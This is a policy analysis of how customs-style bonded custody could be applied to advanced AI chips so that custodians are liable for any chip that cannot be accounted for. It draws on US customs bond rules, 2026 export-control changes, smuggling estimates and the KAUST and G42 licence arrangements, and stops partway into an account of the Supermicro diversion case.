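# Bonded custody of advanced AI chips

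## What a customs bond does, and why chip controls might borrow it

In bonded custody, someone holds goods under a licence and a financial guarantee, and stays liable for them until there is proof of an approved exit. The usual setting is a bonded warehouse, a building or other secured area where an importer can keep foreign goods before paying the import tax, called duty. If the goods go abroad again, the importer never owes the duty. Governments accept the delay because a licensed warehouse keeper has given a financial guarantee that any duty owed on goods leaving the warehouse will be paid.

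The United States restricts where the most powerful AI chips may go, but smugglers appear to have moved hundreds of thousands of them to China. Under a customs-style bond, a licensed custodian would be responsible for each chip until it left custody by an approved route, and would owe money for any chip that nobody could account for. No government or researcher appears to have published such a scheme for chips. Its parts would have to come from customs law, export-control practice, and proposals for a chip registry (a record of each chip's identity, holder, location and fate).

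### Who promises what

A bonded warehouse involves four parties. The importer brings in the goods and owes any duty that falls due. The custodian runs the warehouse under a licence and is responsible for the goods inside. A company that stores its own goods can be both importer and custodian. The surety is a company that promises to pay the government, up to a stated sum, if the party it backs defaults. The government, which in the United States means Customs and Border Protection (CBP), licenses and supervises the warehouse and collects the money owed.

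Unlike an insurer, a surety protects the government rather than the customer who pays for the bond. If the surety has to pay, it will normally try to recover the money from whoever defaulted. The sum stated in the bond, called the bond amount, may be less than the goods are worth.

The importer and the custodian give separate bonds that cover different obligations. The importer's bond covers import duty, and its terms are in section 113.62 of the US customs regulations, *Basic importation and entry bond conditions* (eCFR). The importer and its surety agree to deposit the duty when goods leave the warehouse for use inside the country, and to pay any more that CBP later finds due. They also agree to pay duty on goods still in the warehouse when the legal time limit runs out, which in the United States is five years from importation. They owe duty even on goods that someone has stolen or otherwise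 unlawfully removed, unless another party has paid it or given security for it.

The custodian's bond concerns the goods themselves and is the more interesting one for chips. Section 113.63 (eCFR, *Basic custodial bond conditions*) sets out its main promises in paragraphs (a) to (e). An importer may take out a bond for a single shipment, but the custodian's bond must be continuous, meaning that it stays in force for all the goods that come and go.

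Paragraph (a) deals with receipt. The custodian agrees to accept only merchandise that CBP's regulations allow, to keep the records those regulations require, and to produce them when an officer demands them. The custodian is liable for goods once it has collected them for transport to the warehouse. Some custodians have permission to move goods under what the regulations call the alternative transfer procedure. Such a custodian becomes the "constructive custodian" of the goods and keeps primary responsibility for them wherever they are. Customs law therefore already makes some custodians responsible for goods held elsewhere, and any scheme for chips spread over several data centres would need to do the same.

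Under (b), the custodian must keep the goods safe and follow CBP's rules on handling them, and with CBP's approval may repack or move them when needed to preserve them. Owners can also clean, sort and repack bonded goods under supervision, and some bonded premises are factories. A chip bond would attract few custodians if it did not allow the chips to be used while in custody, because an AI chip in storage earns nothing and loses value quickly.

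Under (c), on disposition, the custodian may dispose of goods only in ways that CBP's regulations authorise, and must file the required reports on time. Duty-free shops, which are a class of bonded warehouse, must also give reasonable assurance that the goods they sell leave the country, a rare case of a custodian being responsible for what a customer does after a sale.

In paragraph (d), the custodian promises to redeliver goods if CBP demands them back because they have gone to an unauthorised place, or to the buyer without CBP's permission. CBP must make the demand within 30 days of discovering the improper delivery. This promise binds only bonded carriers, local haulage firms that move goods by truck or boat, and custodians who use the alternative transfer procedure. These are the people most likely to have goods in transit. Paragraph (e) is a general promise to obey customs law in running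 the premises, vehicles and staff. Elsewhere in the bond, the custodian agrees to pay for the locks and seals, and for CBP officers' expenses where the law requires it.

The custodian's liability for an item ends with the item's discharge, a documented event that closes its account. Customs practice recognises a few such events: export, supply to a ship or aircraft in international traffic, destruction under customs supervision, and domestic release, which is withdrawal for ordinary use inside the country after duty is paid. The importer can remain liable a little longer, because CBP may reassess the duty after the goods have left custody.

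Bonded warehousing grew out of merchants' cash-flow problems. Importers in early eighteenth-century England had to pay duty when their goods landed or find sureties for later payment, and many sold quickly at poor prices to raise the money. Robert Walpole proposed warehousing for tobacco and wine in 1733 as part of an unpopular excise scheme, but Britain did not adopt the system until 1803. The US Congress followed the British model in the Warehousing Act of 1846, repealed it in 1861 and later restored the system; the present version dates from the Tariff Act of 1930. Walpole also wanted a check on fraud, but warehousing became popular because of the relief it gave traders. A chip bond would serve only as a check, so traders would need some other reason to join.

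### One shipment, four endings

Suppose an importer places machine parts worth $1,000,000 in a bonded warehouse, and the duty on them is 10 percent, or $100,000. The importer pays no duty when the parts arrive, and whether it has to pay later depends on how the parts leave the warehouse.

| What happens to the parts | Importer owes | Custodian owes |
|---|---|---|
| Exported, with proof | Nothing | Nothing |
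| Destroyed under CBP supervision | Nothing | Nothing |
| Released for use in the United States | $100,000 in duty | Nothing |
| Found missing | $100,000 in duty | $1,000,000 in damages |

In each row, a surety guarantees the debt of the party that owes, up to the bond amount. Their liability is "joint and several", so CBP can pursue either of them without first pursuing the other.

The last row assumes that someone has removed the parts unlawfully and that nobody has paid the duty. The importer is still bound to pay it. The custodian has broken the promise to keep the goods safe, and section 113.63 sets liquidated damages for that at the value of the goods (more for some classes of merchandise). Liquidated damages are a sum fixed in advance by the bond's terms and owed on default, without proof of actual harm. On the text of the two bonds, the government therefore has claims worth $1,100,000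 over a shipment that would have brought in at most $100,000 in duty.

In the second row, a machine crushes the parts in front of a customs officer, and in the fourth, they vanish overnight. The parts are gone from the warehouse in both cases, but the disappearance costs $1,100,000 more because no one can prove where they went. CBP only has to show that goods came in and that no approved exit followed. It does not have to find the missing crates, identify a thief or trace a buyer.

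The comparison with chips is weak in one respect. In the customs case, the government mostly wants its money, and a surety can pay the lost duty. The worry about a smuggled AI chip is what its new owner will do with it, which no payment can undo, so a chip bond would have to work as a deterrent. Some advanced chips are also subject to duty. In January 2026 the United States raised tariffs on semiconductors at the same performance levels as those in its export rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but collecting that tariff would not keep a chip out of China.

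### US chip controls in December 2026

Such a bond would support the US export controls run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. BIS writes the rules, decides on licence applications and investigates breaches. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and of servers containing them, when they exceed set levels of processing performance. Here, "controlled chip" means any such chip or server that needs a licence for export to some destinations. Most of those in dispute come from Nvidia, the American market leader.

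Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on where the chip is going and who will own it. Chips going to Macau or to a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China) need a licence. So do chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places, even if the company's data centre is elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. BIS introduced this headquarters test in November 2023.

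Two attempts at a worldwide system have failed. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. A draft replacement would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Notice of its interagency review appeared on 26 February 2026, and the Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, Freifeld reported for Reuters. An official said that it had only ever been a draft.

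Meanwhile, direct sales to China became easier. In January 2026, BIS dropped its presumption of refusal for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, and began to judge applications case by case. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, the applicant must show that the sale will not reduce supply for American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. The change covers only exports. The law firm Pillsbury notes that BIS still applies a presumption of refusal to chips sent to China from other countries.

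Dropping the diffusion rule had also left doubt about the headquarters test, which BIS tried to settle on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that Chinese-headquartered firms need a licence wherever they are, and traced the requirement back to 2023. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, treats the guidance as an admission of failure and argues that American firms may have sold an unknown number of chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad during a year of confusion. Its evidence is circumstantial (a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, where many such subsidiaries operate). The guidance let data centres that had received controlled chips without a valid licence keep using them "until further notice",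 as the law firm Hogan Lovells pointed out, and BIS had no custodian from whom it could demand the chips back.

The latest change in the rules took effect on 19 November 2026. With BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the agency formally removed the diffusion rule from the books and turned to remote access, the use of a chip's computing power over a network without possessing the chip. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so a Chinese company could lawfully rent abroad what it could not buy. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are bound for a data centre, in any country, that will supply a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau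 or another D:5 country. (Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. The rule also speaks of "super intelligence" where older ones had "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.)

The same rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers unusually prone to diversion, meaning that controlled chips are sent to a place or user that a licence or the law does not allow. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from that requirement if the parties file certain reports. In July 2026, however, BIS loosened controls by allowing the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive advanced chips there without a licence. At the end of 2026, the rules vary by country, corporate parent and use, and there is no general duty on whoever holds a controlled chip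 to show that they still have it.

### How many chips have gone astray

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Hardly anyone now disputes this, but the number smuggled is still disputed.

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling to China is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Its median for the total through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit measures computing power by comparing each chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100, so a newer B200 counts as about two and a half. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power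 in China and about 3 percent of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

Epoch estimated the figure in two ways. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and newspaper investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the unadjusted total. In one, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that was sending it on to China, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth there. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites.

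Any estimate of undetected smuggling is close to guesswork, as Epoch more or less admits. It assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion has come to light, with 25 percent as the middle value, partly by analogy with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The number of known cases would have to be multiplied by 1.25 if the true rate is 80 percent, and by ten if it is 10 percent.

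The other method starts with vendors inside China, who advertise because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there. Epoch multiplied the number of vendors by the chips each sells in a year, then allowed for buyers who bypass them. It estimated that there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024. Sales per vendor are much less certain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the count of diverted chips, and Epoch blended the two estimates.

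A lower number also circulates. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner does not name the source. It looks like the same Epoch study, which also gives its result as a plain count of chips: 466,000, with a range from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. If so, the two headline figures do not conflict. One counts objects and the other counts computing power, and the second is larger because so many of the smuggled chips were recent models. (The newsletter ChinaTalk has published an estimate of 452,000, which is closer still, but in H100-equivalents.)

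The published estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk based its projection on that estimate, and Epoch used much of the CNAS method for the resale half of its model. The underlying data are also sparse. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.

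Customs statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics also disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap is only suggestive. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research organisation C4ADS, used Chinese government records and trade and corporate data. It also found that shipment through Southeast Asia was a likely route, along with purchases by universities.

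None of these totals includes computing power that Chinese customers rent from data centres abroad. Epoch left it out because most of it was legal in April 2026. For a bond, the figures therefore measure one kind of failure, chips that physically go missing. Even the low end of Epoch's range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is large enough to matter.

### Answering for a chip after the sale

Export controls apply mainly at the point of sale, when the exporter checks the buyer and BIS grants or refuses a licence if one is needed. Once shipped, the chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before anyone switches it on. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that each handover is a chance for diversion. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way of knowing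 where chips end up after the first export.

Export controls still apply after a chip leaves the country. A company that re-exports a controlled chip, or transfers it to someone else in the same country, may need a new licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule also covers a data centre that changes its customers after the chips arrive, whether or not the current holder took part in the original sale. But BIS has to detect a violation and then build a case, which can take years. To detect violations, it relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies that report themselves, and inspections abroad. In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for sending $126 million of machinery to a Chinese company without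 a licence in 2021 and 2022, according to BIS. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the maximum the statute allows.

The existing system can impose heavy penalties, which may well deter a company that is easy to find and able to pay. A front company in Southeast Asia is neither, and it can dissolve once the servers have moved on. The American firm at the top of the chain can reply, often truthfully, that it did not know. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that no company alone can stop smuggling.

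A bond would change what the government has to prove. Megaspeed reportedly received 136,000 processors, of which about 86,000 have been found, leaving a gap of about 50,000. Under export-control law, that gap is a lead for investigators. It may have an innocent explanation, and Huang told the committee that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would continue investigating. If Megaspeed had held the chips as a bonded custodian, it would have had to produce the missing 50,000 or papers showing an approved exit for each. If it could do neither, the gap itself would have been a default. Epoch values the missing hardware at roughly $1.7 billion. Under the customs formula, Megaspeed would have owed at least that much, and its surety would have been liable alongside it up to the bond amount, before anyone had established whether any of the chips were in China.

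## Who would hold the chips, and who could enforce the licence

Megaspeed imported processors for its own cloud business, so as a bonded custodian it would have been policing its own handling of them. Customs law permits this by letting an importer store its own goods in a private bonded warehouse. The keeper of a public bonded warehouse stores other people's goods for a fee, but signs the same custodial bond.

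Customs can allow private warehouses because an owner gains little by sneaking its own goods out. The importer of the machine parts would save $100,000 in duty but risk claims for eleven times that amount. The owner of a controlled chip, however, may itself want to send it to China, and would profit by whatever a Chinese buyer pays above the ordinary price. A good custodian would be able to stop a chip from leaving and would make no money if it left, but none of the obvious candidates fully meets both conditions.

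### Four possible custodians

Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell have the best records at the start, because they build the chips into servers and know which serial numbers went into which machine. After delivery they have much less control. They may see a server again if it needs repair, but they cannot enter a customer's building to count servers. They also earn money on every server they sell, wherever it ends up. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) describes an alleged Supermicro scheme, undetected for a long time, in which servers were assembled in the United States, sent through intermediaries in Southeast Asia and repackaged before delivery to China.

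A cloud provider that owns its chips is like a private warehouse keeper. Its staff run the machines, and it is the only candidate that can produce a particular chip on demand and show it working. It also has more ways than anyone else to profit from misuse. It can sell the hardware, or keep it and rent the computing power to a customer who is legally barred from buying the hardware. The temptation varies by company. Amazon or Microsoft would be risking a very large legitimate business for the price of a few racks, while a young cloud company with one large customer might have no other business to lose.

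Many cloud companies rent space in someone else's data centre. The landlord supplies the building, power, cooling and guards, and the tenant brings the servers, typically in a locked cage that the landlord's staff do not open without permission. This arrangement resembles a public warehouse. The landlord gains nothing from diversion unless someone bribes it, and it would notice a lorry at the loading dock or a cage whose power use had fallen by half. But it cannot tell whether a running server contains the chips listed on the invoice. It also lacks a bonded warehouse keeper's most useful power, which is to refuse to release goods to their owner until customs agrees.

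The last candidate is an independent firm that takes custody on the cloud company's premises. Lenders have long used a version of this called field warehousing, in which a warehouse company takes charge of part of a borrower's site and vouches to the lender for the stock inside. This can go badly wrong if the warehouse company relies on the borrower's staff. In 1963, tanks of vegetable oil that an American Express subsidiary had vouched for in New Jersey turned out to hold mostly water, causing losses of more than $150 million. An independent firm with no keys and no staff on site would in effect be an auditor, and few auditors would agree to be liable for the full value of what they inspect.

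The cloud provider or other operator looks like the least bad custodian, because it is best placed to prevent a loss. Someone else should have to agree before any chips leave the site. Old bonded warehouses had two locks, one for the proprietor and one for the customs officer. For chips, a landlord or an independent firm could hold the second key. BIS once favoured operators too. Its AI Diffusion Rule offered approved companies a general authorisation to build data centres abroad. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, the operator needed its own authorisation, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

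### What an applicant would have to show

Under part 19 of the US customs regulations, anyone who wants to run a bonded warehouse applies to the CBP director of the nearest port, describing the premises and naming the class of warehouse. CBP can look into the applicant's character, experience and finances, examine the building's security, and ask for fingerprints. The applicant must also file a custodial bond. CBP can later suspend or revoke its approval. A chip licence could follow the same steps, but most of the tests would need different criteria.

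A custodian's solvency would matter more than that of most warehouse operators. Epoch's valuation of Megaspeed's missing hardware implies a price of about $34,000 per processor. At that price, a site with 10,000 processors would hold about $340 million of goods, and a thinly funded applicant could not cover their loss.

The customs inquiry into a company's experience would be worth keeping unchanged. Two of the prosecutions in Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* concern companies that could hardly have passed it. ALX Solutions, a California exporter, was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips in the case. Janford Realtor, a Florida company that prosecutors describe as a front, had no legitimate role in the chip industry.

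A chip licence would also need an ownership test, since the export rules depend on where a company's ultimate parent is. BIS would have to review the licence again whenever the custodian's ownership changed. Otherwise a Chinese company could wait until BIS had approved a custodian and then buy it.

BIS already treats a lack of power, cooling or floor space at a site as a sign of possible diversion, and these are easy to check. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so an applicant seeking to hold 10,000 of these chips needs about 12.5 megawatts for the servers alone. If its site has a supply of only 2 megawatts, most of the chips are going somewhere else. The staff with access to the chips matter more than locks and cameras, given that prosecutors blame insiders for the Supermicro diversion. Alvarez & Marsal recommends background checks, limits on what each employee can reach,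 and monitoring of behaviour.

The United States already has a rule for controlled chips in warehouses, a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), which BIS created in January 2025 as part of the diffusion rule. Companies can use it to send controlled chips abroad without an individual licence if the chips are for development, production, or storage before delivery to the final user. ACM still applies because BIS kept it when it removed most of the diffusion rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

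Under the February 2025 text of BIS's *License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)*, the companies that ship or transfer the chips must be able to account for the number that enter and leave each facility, and must update the records at least every six months. The recipient must be a private company that no foreign government controls, and the usual bar on Chinese and other D:5 recipients applies.

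ACM falls far short of a bond. Whoever ships the chips must keep the count, while the warehouse keeper needs no licence for that role and gives no guarantee. The count is updated only every six months, so a lorryload of servers could reach Shenzhen before anyone checked it. ACM also covers chips only on their way to a user, and Hogan Lovells notes that companies may not rely on it for activities such as training an AI model. Once the chips are in use, the duty to count them in and out of a facility ends. Bonded custody would have to continue for the chip's whole working life. It would also have to admit state-backed operators or lose some of the largest buyers in the Gulf.

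### When liability would begin

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia orders a server. A factory assembles it, a freight company flies it to Kuala Lumpur, a distributor stores it for a week, and technicians install it. Custodial liability could begin at the factory gate, at shipment or at installation.

Cloud companies would prefer the bond to begin at installation. By then the custodian has the machine, can check what has arrived, and does not have to pay for anyone else's mistakes. But smugglers often divert chips before they are installed. If the Supermicro allegations are right, the servers went to China through intermediaries, and a bond that began at installation would never have applied to them.

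Starting liability at shipment from the United States would catch such cases, but it would miss chips that a smuggler buys while pretending they are for domestic use. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to China and Hong Kong. According to Morrison Foerster, the network allegedly used straw buyers to make it seem that the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers at several American warehouses replaced the manufacturer's branding with an invented one. The paperwork then described the chips as "adapters" or "contactor controllers", so it showed no shipment of controlled chips that would trigger liability.

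The safest place to start custody is therefore the factory gate. The server maker would be the first custodian, and would remain liable until another licensed custodian signed for the machine. This would inconvenience American buyers, because every server going to an American data centre would also start in bond and need a quick route to domestic release. It would also require the cooperation of governments such as Taiwan's, because many AI servers never pass through an American factory.

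Customs law shows how to cover chips in transit. A bonded carrier promises to use only authorised vehicles, report arrivals and exports, and export goods within the time limits. A local haulier must deliver goods promptly, along with the ticket and manifest that describe them. If chip custodians followed the same practice, the last party to sign for a missing server would be liable for it. A distributor that claimed to have passed a server on would need the next custodian's signature to prove it.

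A company that moves servers among its own sites could use constructive custody, a simpler arrangement in the eCFR bond conditions that keeps a custodian liable for goods wherever they are. Customs designed it for importers with several bonded warehouses and a central inventory that shows where all their goods are, including those in transit.

For a cloud company with twenty data centres, constructive custody could mean one licence, one bond and one set of books. The company could also be custodian of servers in a landlord's building if the lease gave it the right to enter the building and to inspect and remove them. The comparison with customs law is weaker abroad. A constructive custodian in customs law moves goods between bonded warehouses on American territory, all of which CBP can visit. If a cloud company took constructive custody of servers in a rented cage in Jakarta, BIS would have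 no right to go in and inspect them.

Epoch's smuggling estimates imply that the world had over 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and nobody had signed a custodial bond for any of them. BIS has tried two ways of dealing with chips already in use. Its May 2026 guidance let data centres keep using unlicensed chips, and even dispose of them, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. Its November 2026 rule set a deadline for data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. They must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or BIS may restrict their future supplies.

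A bonding scheme could let a company declare its older chips without penalty when it first applies to hold new ones. Honest companies would probably comply, but a company that had already sold some of its chips to China would declare only those it still had. BIS would therefore need to compare each declaration with the manufacturers' sales records, though chips that had passed through several resellers would be hard to match to a current holder.

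### Enforcing the licence abroad

Customs officers have the right to enter a bonded warehouse in Los Angeles, but BIS officers have no power to enter a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Many of the chips that a bond would cover are in places like Johor. BIS can impose duties on the owners and operators of foreign data centres, as the November 2026 rule shows, but checking whether they comply is harder.

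BIS would struggle to inspect so many sites even if every government allowed the inspections. Congress increased its budget by 23 percent for fiscal year 2026 and reserved several million dollars for semiconductor enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster. But CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report from April on staff shortages and licensing delays at the agency, and a new class of licence would add to both. Custodians could pay for their own inspections, as customs bonds sometimes require, but this would not produce more trained inspectors. BIS also may not be free to design such a scheme on its own. According to BIS (2026), the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

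American officials can at least visit if the host government consents. BIS stations an export control officer in the United Arab Emirates who works with the local authorities. In Singapore, ALX Solutions failed a BIS end-use check, in which officials verify that goods have gone to the declared user, and the police have investigated Megaspeed. Both governments have good reasons to cooperate. But a government competing for data-centre investment may prefer not to look closely, and it can withdraw its consent if relations with the United States worsen. Under the November rule, BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on chip exports to them.

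BIS can also write the duties of custody into an export licence, which requires no treaty. To get the chips, the buyer accepts inspections, inventories and limits on use, and if it breaks the terms, BIS can refuse to let it have any more. This is a serious threat to a company that plans to expand, but it means little to a front company that wanted a single shipment and intends to disappear.

A bond would help most when the custodian is a front company. If an American surety guarantees the custodian's debt before the chips leave, BIS can claim the money in the United States without sending anyone to Johor. The chips' location matters much less for collecting on a bond than for seizing a server, but it still matters for checking that the chips are there. A custodian could send a forged inventory or photographs of somebody else's servers, so someone independent would have to visit from time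 to time.

An international body could supply the inspectors. The closest model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors count and seal nuclear material under safeguards agreements with individual states. They routinely enter sites that would never admit an American official. But their access depends on the state concerned, and North Korea expelled them in 2002 and 2009. The agency also cannot fine anyone. Chips pose a further political difficulty, because safeguards apply to nearly all states without nuclear weapons, whereas US chip controls are aimed mainly at China. If China joined the body, it would be helping to enforce an embargo against itself, and if it stayed out, the inspectors would have no access to the country where the missing chips were most likely to be.

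Allied and partner governments could form a small group and recognise one another's custodians. Alvarez & Marsal expects such groups to coordinate export controls and cloud standards better than broad multilateral forums, which it thinks are unlikely to agree on binding commitments quickly enough. It also warns that controls weaken when allies' definitions differ, because buyers will go through whichever country has the loosest terms.

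Customs also offers a precedent for sharing the guarantee. Under the TIR Convention, a sealed lorry can cross several countries on one document, and a national association in each country guarantees the duty. If goods go missing, the country where they disappeared claims from its own association, which recovers the money through an international chain of guarantors. Under a similar scheme for chips, Malaysia would be paid when a bonded chip disappeared there, which would give its government a financial reason to look for missing chips. TIR works partly because every member wants to protect its own customs revenue. Few governments other than the US government have an equally direct interest in where Nvidia's chips end up, so the payment might have to be their main motive.

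The United States could begin with licence conditions and a bond payable at home, and negotiate inspection rights country by country. Two operators in the Gulf already work under terms similar to the licence conditions and bond.

### KAUST and G42

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, runs a supercomputer called Shaheen III. One part uses conventional processors, and another uses graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most AI runs on. The GPU part was the fastest computer in the Middle East in June 2026 and ranked 22nd in the world. It operates under a US export licence with detailed conditions, and the Commerce Department has approved the firm Alvarez & Marsal as its "third-party security consultant".

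Alvarez & Marsal describes a role that begins during the system's design and continues while it runs. The consultant checks compliance continuously, must escalate problems, and reports in a form that the government has validated. The wider controls include an inventory by serial number, documents that trace the hardware from purchase to retirement, and approval of each research project before its members get access. KAUST already had a committee, dating from 2009, that evaluated research computing projects, and it added the export-licence checks to the committee's work.

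KAUST's documents support part of this account. Its *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) covers the conventional part of Shaheen III and a smaller cluster called Ibex. In it, the university acknowledges that the machines are subject to US export controls and tells users to obey the licence conditions. The rules ban military and intelligence work and require screening of outside users. Project leaders on Shaheen III must report all their work on the machine at least every three months. A user who breaks the rules can lose access or be dismissed. KAUST's *GPU/Export-Controlled Component Procurement Procedure* describes an approval process for buying restricted chips. The university also has an export compliance team whose work extends to Shaheen III, according to its job advertisement *Export Compliance Coordinator*. The 2024 rules do not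 mention an outside consultant or cover the GPU part, so the description of the consultant's job there comes from the consultant.

Alvarez & Marsal has a commercial interest, which it discloses. It holds the KAUST appointment, and its team helped design the G42 arrangements at a previous employer. Its white paper proposes making independent consultants a regular part of large AI exports, which would create more work for firms like it.

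Alvarez & Marsal's estimates of cost and delay are useful but may be optimistic. For a typical large AI programme that starts without the necessary staff, the firm expects the first verified operation at scale to take 12 to 36 months. It puts the expense at a single-digit percentage of the total cost of owning and running the system. The delay could be the bigger obstacle, because Nvidia releases a new generation of chips roughly every year, and a buyer that waited three years would be installing old hardware. The firm says the main constraint is a shortage of people who understand export law, AI security and cloud engineering together. It also concedes that KAUST and G42 had unusual advantages, including the backing of heads of state, years to plan, and individually negotiated licence conditions.

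G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the Emirati state. It keeps its controlled chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security and access controls that it developed with the American and Emirati governments. G42 has automated most of these controls and built them into its computing platform, whereas KAUST relies heavily on committees. Alvarez & Marsal reports that BIS has referred to the framework as a model for future licences. One of G42's largest computers, run by its subsidiary Core42, is in Buffalo, New York, where American officials would have territorial jurisdiction.

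A July 2026 BIS rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2026), now lets G42 and Core42 receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep the privilege. To justify the rule, BIS cites the UAE's military and commercial ties with the United States and its improving export controls, but does not mention the Regulated Technology Environment. The address column in the list of approved recipients is blank for both companies. BIS has apparently not tied its approval to any building or inventory, whereas CBP approves a bonded warehouse at a particular place.

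Alvarez & Marsal cites the speed of Shaheen III and the quality of the AI models that G42 has trained as evidence that the arrangements work. These achievements show that a computer can perform well under strict controls, but they don't show whether all the chips are still there. The results of an inventory would be much better evidence of that.

Neither arrangement settles who would pay for a missing chip. Alvarez & Marsal lists the manufacturer, integrator, operator, overseeing consultant and host state as parties that might share liability, but leaves open how policymakers should divide it. The consultant's described duties are to verify and report, which makes it something like a resident inspector. KAUST is more like the keeper of a private bonded warehouse, but without a published bond to guarantee its commitments. If a rack disappeared from Shaheen III, BIS could withdraw the licence,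 refuse to approve further chips and investigate a possible export violation, but it would have to build a case to recover any money.

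## Proving that a chip is the one on the record

If a rack disappeared from a bonded data centre, someone would have to notice before BIS could claim on the bond. The custodian could make the loss harder to notice by putting something else in the rack's place. American prosecutors say that smugglers have already done this with thousands of Supermicro servers.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw had co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". In their press release, prosecutors referred to the company only as a "U.S. Manufacturer", but Supermicro confirmed its connection to the three men the same day in *Super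 Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) and noted that it was not a defendant.

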